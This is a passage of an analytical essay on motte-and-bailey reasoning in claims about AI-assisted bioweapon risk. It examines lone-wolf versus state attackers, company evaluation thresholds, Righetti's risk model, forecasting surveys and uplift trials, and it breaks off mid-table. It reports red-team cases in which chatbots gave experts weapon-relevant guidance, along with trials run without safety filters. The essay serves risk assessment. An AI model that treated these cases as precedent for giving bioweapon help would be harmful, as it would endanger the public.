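# Motte-and-Bailey Problems in Arguments That AI-Assisted Bioweapons Are No Longer a Worry

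## The lone-wolf argument and the motte-and-bailey

People who write about artificial intelligence and biological weapons make two claims that are easy to confuse. The narrow claim is that AI-assisted bioterrorism by lone wolves, meaning individuals or very small groups with no organisation or state behind them, gets too much weight. The broad claim is that AI-enabled biological threats of every kind are negligible. A person can accept the narrow claim and still worry a great deal about government weapons programmes or well-funded terrorist groups, as some specialists do, but accepting the broad claim means giving up those worries too.

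A claim about lone wolves can easily be taken as a claim about all attackers. A hypothetical essay titled "The AI bioweapon scare is over" might argue that an untrained person with a chatbot still has to do difficult laboratory work, that most such people would fail, and that AI companies nevertheless build much of their biological testing around them. A reader who sees the title and reads about no other kind of attacker may well conclude that the combination of AI and biology is no longer a worry. The essay doesn't support that conclusion, even if everything it argues is right, because it has no evidence on states, organised groups, or what a trained biologist could do with the same software. If a critic objects, the author can truthfully reply that the argument only concerned lone wolves, and then give the next essay an equally sweeping title. Asserting a bold claim when unchallenged and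 retreating to an easily defended one when pressed is called a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle.

The confusion can do practical harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House was working to strengthen its safeguards against biological attack. Its team of experts had grown to as many as 30 people under President Biden, but staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration had depleted it, and officials increasingly feared that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. An official who believes the narrow claim would direct some of the new effort at attackers other than lone wolves, while one who believes the broad claim would have one less reason to make the effort.

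### Uplift, novices and two kinds of AI

A risk is over-weighted when its share of attention is larger than its share of the total risk. This can be true whether the total risk is large or small.

Most of the evidence in this debate concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. A chatbot that answers a hard question correctly gives no uplift if a search engine would have found the same answer as easily. Even a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes can give substantial uplift to someone who has no other source of help. Uplift therefore depends as much on the person as on the software. Much of the public discussion has been about novices, people with little or no laboratory experience.

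"AI" also covers two different technologies here. A large language model (LLM) is a general AI model that works through text, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules or sequences. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that its writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results. Almost anyone can get an LLM to explain its output, but design tools are mostly useful to people who already know what to put in and how to read what comes out.

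That gap is closing. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. David Manheim, another researcher in the same article, said that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." An author who has looked only at what chatbots do for beginners has therefore covered only part of the subject.

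### How the lone wolf came to dominate

Events in 2023 did a good deal to make the lone wolf prominent. That year Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box a little bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), a chatbot had supplied the recipe for the box's contents, a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly.

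According to Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned ChatGPT, put the unassembled pieces into tubes and packed the box that a colleague took to the White House. This showed that a chatbot could give accurate instructions to an expert who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. No novice took part and nobody assembled the pieces, so the demonstration does not prove what any malicious person could now do, though it is easy to remember it that way.

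Casagrande described a wider risk than the scene suggests. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing models for AI developers since February 2023, using several dozen questions that covered the whole course of a weapons project. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he told a Senate forum that models could help people with little training as well as experienced scientists, who have no formal training in some of the later stages. He conceded that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to measure how much LLMs would help an attacker. He also warned against viewing AI safety through "a narrow lens".

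Gryphon's first client for this work was Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the concern to the US Senate in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) was carefully worded. Amodei wrote that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued for two or three years without safeguards, AI could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack. Those actors could include small states, militias, cults and individuals, and the testimony does not single out any of them. The news coverage was more specific. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported Amodei's warning that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors".

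By 2026 Amodei had himself made the individual central to his argument. *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from the point that mass killing takes both motive and ability. The people able to release a plague mostly have long scientific training. They tend to be disciplined and have a lot to lose, so they seldom want to do it. Amodei suspects that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. A sufficiently capable AI would break that correlation by raising the "disturbed loner" to the level of a PhD virologist. There are many malicious people of average ability, and only one of them has to succeed.

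This is a serious argument, and the numbers in it explain why a person might give the lone wolf so much weight. In a footnote Amodei contrasts two dangers. For seizing power, he worries most about the strongest actors. For destruction, where attack is much easier than defence, he thinks society has to guard against "the most numerous threats, which are likely to be smaller actors". His empirical claim is more modest than the picture of the loner might suggest: by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements indicated that LLMs might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. (Tripling a very small chance can still leave a small one, so the figure says little without a starting point.)

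He also anticipates the objection that he has picked the wrong attacker. He grants that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project of several months, but says that looking only at them "ignores ideologically motivated terrorists", who will put in the time. He adds that people who already have expertise may become able to do more damage than before. Anyone who quotes the essay as being only about loners omits these passages.

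Much of the debate conflates "lone wolf", which describes a person's backing, with "novice", which describes a person's skill. One of Amodei's examples is Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. If he did, he was a lone wolf but also an expert. A study showing that beginners get little from a chatbot would show almost nothing about experts like him, so it cannot settle even the narrow claim without other evidence.

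The AI companies' safety policies gave the novice a more formal role. These policies require a company to add certain protections if a model can do certain dangerous things. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the next level, "Critical", when it helps experts develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that OpenAI (2026) announced in May to meet new legal requirements, keeps the novice test almost unchanged as the middle of three tiers.

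Starting with novices is sensible. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning that the attacker could not have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. A novice who makes a known pathogen is a clear example. It is much harder to tell what AI added for a state laboratory, which may have had the skill for decades. Novices are therefore probably easier to build a test around, but they aren't necessarily the most likely or most dangerous attackers.

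The companies' "novice" is also more skilled than a novice in the ordinary sense. OpenAI defines the term as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Fortune (2025), explaining OpenAI's phrase "novice uplift", described people "with limited scientific knowledge". Anthropic does not use the word and sets its threshold at help for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", giving an undergraduate science degree as an example. Because it includes groups, even this threshold is not limited to lone wolves.

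The companies have also considered actors other than lone wolves. Anthropic (2023) began publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains these thresholds, in September of that year, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". OpenAI, in a post about its future models, named highly skilled actors alongside people with minimal expertise. US government policy was also broader. As Peppin et al. (2025) describe, President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, singled out biological threats for testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which are much closer to design tools than to chatbots. An author can reasonably say that lone wolves dominate the discussion, but should say which discussion, because press coverage, company testing and government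 policy differ on this.

### Critics who want more attention, and critics who want less

Critics of the focus on lone wolves agree on little else, and some of them want more work on biological threats. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, object to the fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" because they think it leaves states, terrorist groups and other weapons under-examined. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer likewise said they worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

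In *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that nobody had explained how an AI model would let untrained people make a new bioweapon, and that governments should regulate physical steps such as DNA synthesis instead of software. Models have improved a lot since then, so his doubts about what they can do need fresh evidence. But the structure of his argument is still instructive. He doubts that AI could help people without expertise and equipment, then adds that "anyone with such capabilities already likely wouldn't need AI".

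That short addition turns a doubt about one kind of attacker into something close to the broad claim, because if novices cannot use the help and experts do not need it, AI makes no difference to anybody. It is also the weaker half of the argument, since Casagrande had reported a few weeks earlier that models could help experienced scientists with matters outside their training. Ball himself does not treat the danger as negligible. He calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and identity checks on the customers of automated laboratories. But a reader who remembers the two doubts and forgets the remedies will end up less worried than Ball is.

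### The castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this sort of movement in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), borrowing the term from a medieval system of defence. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark, damp and very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, enclosed by a ditch. People want to live in the bailey, and the ditch keeps out small raiding parties. In a serious attack, everyone retreats to the tower, then returns to the bailey when the attackers give up.

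In an argument, the bailey is the position a person wants to hold but can defend only weakly. The motte is the duller position to which that person retreats. Shackel was criticizing postmodernist philosophers, and one of his examples is a book title. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called their book *The Social Construction of Reality*, a startling claim, but explained early on that they meant the construction of people's beliefs about reality, a much less startling one. Commentary on AI often has the same gap between a bold title and a modest text.

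Here the broad claim is the bailey and the narrow claim is the motte. The broad claim is attractive because it is simple and reassuring, and because accepting it would free up a great deal of time and money. But a single credible route by which AI helps a state, an organised group or a skilled individual cause serious harm would refute it.

The lone-wolf argument fits the motte-and-bailey pattern imperfectly. Shackel describes the simplest mottes as trivial truths, but the narrow claim is open to dispute. Amodei gives reasons to reject it, and an author who asserts it needs to give some evidence about where attention goes and where the risk lies. The narrow claim is only easier to defend than the broad one. It is also worth defending for its own sake, and many authors hold it as their actual position. The pattern requires movement between the two claims, so an author who clearly asserts only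 the narrow one has not committed a motte-and-bailey just because some readers took it for the broad one.

### The same slide in warnings

People on either side of the debate can use a motte-and-bailey. Someone raising the alarm can claim that "anyone with a chatbot can now start a pandemic" (the bailey) and, when questioned, retreat to the claim that "models give accurate answers to some expert questions" (the motte). In 2023, for example, readers could take the test tubes at the White House as evidence that the barriers had gone, while Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which summarised more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts, described the effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

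Hersman and Nelson write that Casagrande's box showed how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering bioweapons, but in the next sentence they write that the barriers "have been lowered". The second claim is weaker, because a lowered barrier, unlike a collapsed one, may still stop nearly everybody. The shift looks much more like loose phrasing than strategy, but a reader could come away believing either claim.

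Amodei leaves a similar gap. Near the start of his essay he writes that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but in the section on biology he writes that over a few years there is "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties possibly in the millions. A sceptic might call the disclaimer a motte, but would have to show that Amodei fell back on it when someone challenged the stronger sentence and returned to the stronger sentence afterwards.

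## Writing down the exact claim and what it implies for total risk

An author can avoid much of the confusion between the narrow claim and the broad one by writing down exactly what the claim covers before drafting. Seven fields are enough: the actor, the weapon, the type of AI, the period, the safeguards assumed, the measure, and the recommended action. Each field can be filled in narrowly or broadly, and moving from narrow to broad requires an extra premise that somebody has to defend. For the lone-wolf argument, the form might look like this.

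| Field | Narrow filling | Wide filling | Premise needed to move from narrow to wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices acting alone or in very small groups | Every attacker, including experts, organised groups and states | AI gives the other attackers no significant help |
| Weapon | A known virus that spreads between people | Any biological weapon | AI helps no more with other agents |
| Type of AI | LLMs | LLMs, biological design tools and the agents that run them | Design tools add nothing important |
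| Period | Models released by mid-2025 | Models now and for years to come | Later models will not help much more |
| Safeguards | Models with their developers' protections working | Any model, including copies without protections | Attackers cannot get unprotected models, or gain nothing from them |
| Measure | Share of attention compared with share of risk | Level of risk | The total is small |
| Action | Move some testing effort to other attackers | Drop the effort | The effort protects against nobody else who matters |

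The actor field has to record skill as well as backing. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research non-profit GovAI, sorts possible attackers into non-expert individuals, highly skilled individuals, and groups at three levels of capability, the most capable of which probably have state backing. If a paper's evidence concerns only non-experts, the entry has to be "novices acting alone", because "lone wolves" would include trained people like Bruce Ivins.

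The period field goes out of date fastest. An essay from late 2026 that relies on tests of mid-2025 models, which newer models have since replaced, needs to include a reason to think the newer ones would do no better on the same tests.

A completed form can be rewritten as a sentence: "Companies testing LLMs in 2026 devote a larger share of their biological testing to novices acting alone than such people contribute to the risk, so they should move some of it to trained biologists and organised groups." The sentence is clumsy, but a critic can tell what would refute it. The hypothetical essay "The AI bioweapon scare is over" makes the broad version of the claim in nearly every field, at least in its title, so it needs nearly every premise in the last column.

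All seven premises must be true at once, which is less likely than it looks. If an author finds each premise 80% likely and the premises are independent, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8^7, or about 21%. Real premises tend to be correlated (if design tools add nothing important, experts probably gain less from AI too), so the true figure would be higher. Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people multiply a string of probabilities, forget that the truth of one premise can make the next more likely, and get an answer that is too low. Even allowing for this, an author can be fairly confident of each premise without having good reason to be confident that all seven are true.

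### Share of attention and level of risk

The measure field causes the most trouble, because "lone wolves get too much weight" has two readings that sound alike.

One claim is that lone wolves are over-weighted, meaning that their share of the attention exceeds their share of the risk. This can be true whatever the total risk is. Suppose lone wolves get 60% of the attention and account for 30% of the risk (both figures are invented). They are over-weighted by the same amount whether all attackers together cause an expected 100 deaths a year or 100,000.

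The other reading is that lone-wolf attacks are less likely than people thought. That lowers the total risk, but it doesn't show whether lone wolves get too much attention. If funders had been giving lone wolves 2% of their attention, that might still be too little even after a large cut in the estimated risk.

The two readings need different evidence. A researcher can show that lone wolves are less likely to succeed than people thought by studying only lone wolves. Showing that they are over-weighted means comparing their share of attention with their share of the total risk, so the researcher also has to measure attention, in money, tests or newspaper articles, and estimate the risk from every other kind of attacker. The usual version of the argument is based only on what novices can do with a chatbot. That is some evidence that lone wolves are less likely to succeed, but only half of what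 is needed to show that they are over-weighted.

"Share of the risk" is ambiguous. It can mean a share of the total risk or a share of the change due to AI. In another invented case, all attackers together pose 100 units of risk before AI, and lone wolves account for 10 of them. AI then adds 15 units to the lone wolves and 5 to everybody else. Lone wolves now account for 25 of the 120 total units, or 21%, but for 15 of the 20 units that AI added, or 75%. A company that spent 60% of its testing on lone wolves would be giving them far too much weight by the first measure and too little by the second.

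Righetti uses the second measure to explain why he chose to study lone wolves. They are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so future AI could make a bigger difference to them. This is a real objection to the narrow claim, and it resembles OpenAI's reason for tracking only "net new" dangers. To answer it, an author must first pick a measure. The author could then argue, for instance, that AI adds more to the danger from groups than people assume, or that biosecurity funders should care about the level of danger whatever its cause.

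Cutting work on lone wolves doesn't automatically follow either. If the world spends too little on biological threats overall, that work could get too large a share of the budget and still too little money. The remedy would then be to add work on other attackers without cutting the existing work.

### How far the total falls

Suppose an author establishes that the risk from lone wolves is much lower than people thought. Calculating the effect on total risk then takes a few lines of algebra.

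Let *T* be the total risk, measured in expected deaths per year, and let *s* be the share of it that comes from lone wolves. Their part is then *sT*, and everyone else's is (1 − *s*)*T*. Now cut the lone-wolf part by a fraction *c* and leave the rest alone:

new total = (1 − *c*)*sT* + (1 − *s*)*T* = *T* − *scT* = *T*(1 − *sc*)

The total therefore falls by *s* times *c*. With the invented figures *s* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.9, it falls by 27%. If the original total was 1,000 expected deaths a year, expected deaths from lone wolves fall from 300 to 30, those from everyone else stay at 700, and the new total is 730.

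Keeping the same 90% cut and varying the share gives the following.

| Lone wolves' share of the risk (*s*) | Fall in the total when their risk drops by 90% | What remains of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 30% | 27% | 73% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |

The smaller the share of total risk that comes from lone wolves (*s*), the less reassuring a cut in their risk is about the total. Even proof that lone wolves pose no risk at all (*c* = 1) would lower the estimate of total risk by no more than *s*.

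The two claims therefore conflict. For a given amount of attention, the smaller *s* is, the more over-weighted lone wolves are. But an argument about lone wolves can bring total risk close to zero only if *s* is close to 1. Anyone who calls lone wolves a minor part of the problem, and then treats good news about them as good news about the whole problem, is using two different values of *s*.

The evidence can support a larger fall in total risk only if it also applies to the other attackers. If their risk falls by a fraction *d*, the total falls by *sc* + (1 − *s*)*d*. With *s* = 0.3, a 90% fall in the total would require *d* to be about 0.86 even if lone wolves posed no risk. The argument would therefore depend mostly on evidence about attackers who are not lone wolves.

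(The algebra works exactly for expected deaths, which add up across attackers as long as no attacker appears in two categories. Annual probabilities add up only approximately, but for small numbers the error is tiny: two independent 1% chances give a 1.99% chance that at least one of the events happens.)

### Righetti's model of the lone wolf

Righetti's report is the most detailed public attempt to quantify *sT*, the lone-wolf part, and a good example of a properly scoped claim. He counts groups of up to five people as lone wolves, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He excludes state programmes, larger groups and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax, and says his results are best seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given capability.

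The model is a chain of six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money to buy equipment
- the fraction of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the fraction of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside it, including the police
- the chance per year that such a person would actually try
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic
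- the number of deaths if it did

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and others. He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. In a randomised trial, AI would have to raise by 10 percentage points the proportion of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also have to help STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rated satisfactory. These conditions are hypothetical. When the non-profit Active Site ran a trial of mid-2025 models, it found no significant effect on a simpler set of laboratory tasks.

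The summary of the report gives these point values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
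| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(In the original, the label on the third row describes people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed estimates show that the numbers are success rates.)

The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. Census and university data support the number of people, and natural pandemics give some guide to the number of deaths. The evidence for the chance that somebody would try is much weaker. One of Righetti's methods assumes that attempts at epidemic terrorism worldwide are about as frequent as publicly recorded attempts by Americans to assassinate their president. His estimates for biology PhDs range from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of a hundred.

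Total risk also depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would last three months and about one in twelve would last a year. This gives some support to Amodei's concession that disturbed loners may not see a long project through. It also means AI would have to help novices succeed within a few months to make a large difference, because most would not keep going longer than that.

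The reviewers were six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Their results are below, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI scenario | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
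| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' medians | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

In the model, AI increases the risk, because the scenario raises some of the inputs and lowers none. The size of the risk is uncertain both with and without AI, and the two ranges overlap heavily because most of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever want to do this, is common to both columns.

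The reviewers' agreement is some evidence, but weaker than eleven independent estimates would be. They had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, and people's estimates tend to shift towards figures they have just seen. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On several parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay outside another's, and one reviewer did not believe that AI would solve a lone wolf's technical problems at all.

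### Why the point values give a different answer

Multiplying the point values does not reproduce the published results. For the biology PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable people, and at 0.3 attempts per million that is a 0.6% chance of an attack each year. The STEM graduates add 0.2% and the others 0.07%. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%, close to the published 0.15%. But multiplying by 2.5 million deaths gives roughly 4,300 a year, more than twice the published 2,000. In the AI scenario, the same arithmetic gives 1.4% and 34,000 deaths, compared with the published 1.0% and 14,000.

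Nobody made a mistake here. Righetti treats each parameter as a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from every range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The published figures are the medians of the results, but the 2.5 million deaths is a mean. Righetti's range for deaths goes from 100,000 to 10 million and is strongly skewed, with many moderate epidemics and a few enormous ones. A lognormal distribution (the skewed bell shape he uses) with that range has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of only 1 million. With 1 million in the last row, the point values give about 1,700 and 14,000 deaths, very close to what he published. The small gaps that remain in the probabilities have similar causes: several other point values are also above the middle of their ranges, and the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.

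The choice between mean and median matters when quoting the model. "2,000 expected deaths" is the median of a wide range of possible expected values. A single figure that accounts for all the uncertainty would be the mean across the simulations. If the results are roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means about four times the medians, near 8,000 deaths without the AI scenario and nearly 60,000 with it. Righetti illustrated the difference for his reviewers with a hypothetical attack that has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is about 1.05 million (he gives 1.4 million, but the figures do not add up to that), and nearly all of it comes from the least likely outcome. It is therefore true that the typical attack would be far smaller, but that fact reveals almost nothing about the expected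 number of deaths.

### What a sceptic can take out

Because the model is a simple chain, a sceptic can change one link and see how the result changes. Two such changes are especially relevant to the lone-wolf debate.

The first concerns novices. Without the AI scenario, Righetti's median chance of an attack is 0.35% a year from biology PhDs, 0.1% from STEM graduates and 0.05% from others, so biology PhDs account for roughly 70% of the lone-wolf risk. The rule of *s* times *c* applies within this category too, so perfect proof that nobody without a biology PhD could succeed would lower the lone-wolf risk by about 30%. In the AI scenario, the point values put more than 80% of the risk with people who have no biology PhD. Evidence that AI doesn't help novices would then rule out most of the increase, but not all. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate and helped nobody else, the annual chance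 of an epidemic would still rise from 0.17% to 0.29%, based on the point values.

Righetti's other change is to assume that if AI made success more likely, twice as many of the capable STEM graduates and others would try. He has no direct evidence for this, and one reviewer considered the same adjustment but rejected it as too speculative. Without it, the point values for the AI scenario fall from 1.4% to 0.8%. About two fifths of the result therefore depends on a guess about motive, and an author who finds that guess implausible has a specific and fair criticism.

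A more sweeping sceptic might divide the risk by ten. The cut has to apply to both columns, because cutting only the AI scenario would leave 1,400 expected deaths with AI and 2,000 without it, which would imply that AI makes the world safer. With both columns cut, AI raises the annual chance from 0.015% to 0.1% and expected deaths from 200 to 1,400.

That cut would matter for policy. Righetti values the original increase of 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and judges that it meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). An increase of 1,200 deaths, worth about $10 billion, probably would not. But 1,400 expected deaths a year is hard to call negligible. Righetti cites a count showing that terrorist attacks with biological agents, mostly anthrax, salmonella or ricin, killed nine people in total from 1970 to 2019.

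The remaining 1,400 covers only the lone-wolf part. A tenfold cut means *c* = 0.9, so the total falls by 0.9 times *s*. We can't calculate *s* from Righetti's model, because he made no matching estimate for anyone other than lone wolves.

### Why a survey of all human-caused epidemics does not fill the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) seems to supply the missing total. It summarises forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The experts also gave forecasts that assumed AI had reached various levels of skill. The median rose to about 1.5% for several of these levels, including one at which AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting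 laboratory experiments.

If we could simply subtract the chance from lone wolves from the chance from all causes, the figures without AI would be 0.3% minus 0.15%, leaving 0.15% for everyone else, and *s*, the lone-wolf share, would be a half. With AI, 1.5% minus 1.0% would leave 0.5%, and *s* would be two thirds.

The subtraction fails because the two numbers don't measure a whole and one of its parts. The institute's category includes accidents, such as a virus escaping from a research laboratory, as well as deliberate attacks by anyone. It counts only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while Righetti starts at 10,000, though this difference matters less because about 95% of the death tolls in his model are above 100,000. The AI conditions also differ, since one is a written virology test and the other combines a laboratory trial with an assessment of attack plans. In the survey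 scenario Righetti found to be the closest match, the forecasts went from 0.3% to about 2%.

Even with identical definitions, subtracting one group's median from another's would be unreliable. Three forecasters might put the total risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and the lone-wolf part at 0.1%, 0.02% and 1.9% respectively. The median total minus the median lone-wolf part is 0.2%, but the forecasters' own figures for everyone else are 0%, 0.28% and 0.1%, with a median of 0.1%. Real forecasts are at least as scattered. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey by the institute, in which the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, with a quarter of respondents at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. Righetti's own range for lone wolves reaches 1.4%, and subtracting that from 0.3%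 would give a negative risk for everyone else.

People can also misuse the 1.5% by itself if they treat it as the experts' current forecast for 2028 now that AI has passed the test. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The respondents whom Parry and colleagues surveyed after that result still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different panel answering a slightly different question, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters who learn that AI has passed a test may decide that the test meant less than they had thought.

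The safeguards a claim assumes affect its risk estimate as much as the AI does. The 2025 panel's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, that estimate fell to 0.4%. Righetti's 1.0% estimate assumes no new safeguards. An author who compares these figures without naming the safeguards may mistake the effect of different policies for a disagreement about AI.

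To estimate *s* properly, someone would have to ask each respondent for a single estimate of total risk and have them divide it among lone wolves, organised groups, states and accidents. The death toll, year, AI scenario and safeguards would have to be the same throughout. An author without such an estimate can still show how much total risk would fall for several values of *s*, and say which value the conclusion needs.

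## Checking which claims the experiments support

The fields that describe a claim also describe an experiment, since every study of uplift tested particular people using particular AI models on a particular task at a particular time. An author who writes these down beside the claim can see where it goes beyond the evidence, and either narrow it or find another reason to believe the extra part.

It also helps to write two sentences about each study before citing it, one stating a claim the results support and the other an unsupported claim that a hurried reader might take from them. The table below does this for four studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial by Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices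 on computer-based ("in silico") problems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the think tank RAND of AI agents without any human participants.

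| Study | Who, and with which AI | Task and date | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, with mid-2025 LLMs or the internet alone | Eight weeks of laboratory work, June to August 2025 | With mid-2025 LLMs, the great majority of novices still could not finish a demanding series of laboratory tasks in eight weeks. | AI does not help people make biological weapons. |
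| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with mid-2025 LLMs or the internet alone | Difficult written and coding problems, around mid-2025 | Mid-2025 LLMs made novices much more accurate on hard biology problems. | AI makes a novice four times as likely to build a biological weapon. |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Ten laboratory employees new to bench work, with ChatGPT o1 or the internet alone | A routine three-day experiment, published December 2025 | Researchers can measure uplift by watching beginners in a real laboratory. | AI triples a beginner's chance of success. |
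| Lee and colleagues | Seven LLM agents and no people | Choosing and running biological design tools, published 2026 | LLM agents can carry out many of the first steps in using a design tool. | A novice with an LLM agent can design a dangerous pathogen. |

The first sentence in the last column generalizes from novices to everybody, from mid-2025 models to all models, and from eight weeks of work to any amount. A writer can broaden the claim this way just by leaving out qualifiers to shorten it.

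### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

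Three of the five tasks made up what the researchers called the core sequence. These tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic code, although the trial used a safer virus that cannot multiply by itself. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

That P value means that if LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the LLM group about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that LLMs made no difference.

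The trial's confidence interval is too wide to treat "no significant difference" as "no effect". The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, and its 95% interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to success rates of 1.6% to 17% with it. So the result fits anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

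The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead.

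The researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled data from all five tasks. The model produced two more estimates, and the interval for one of them happens to end at the same number as the original interval.

| What the ratio measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
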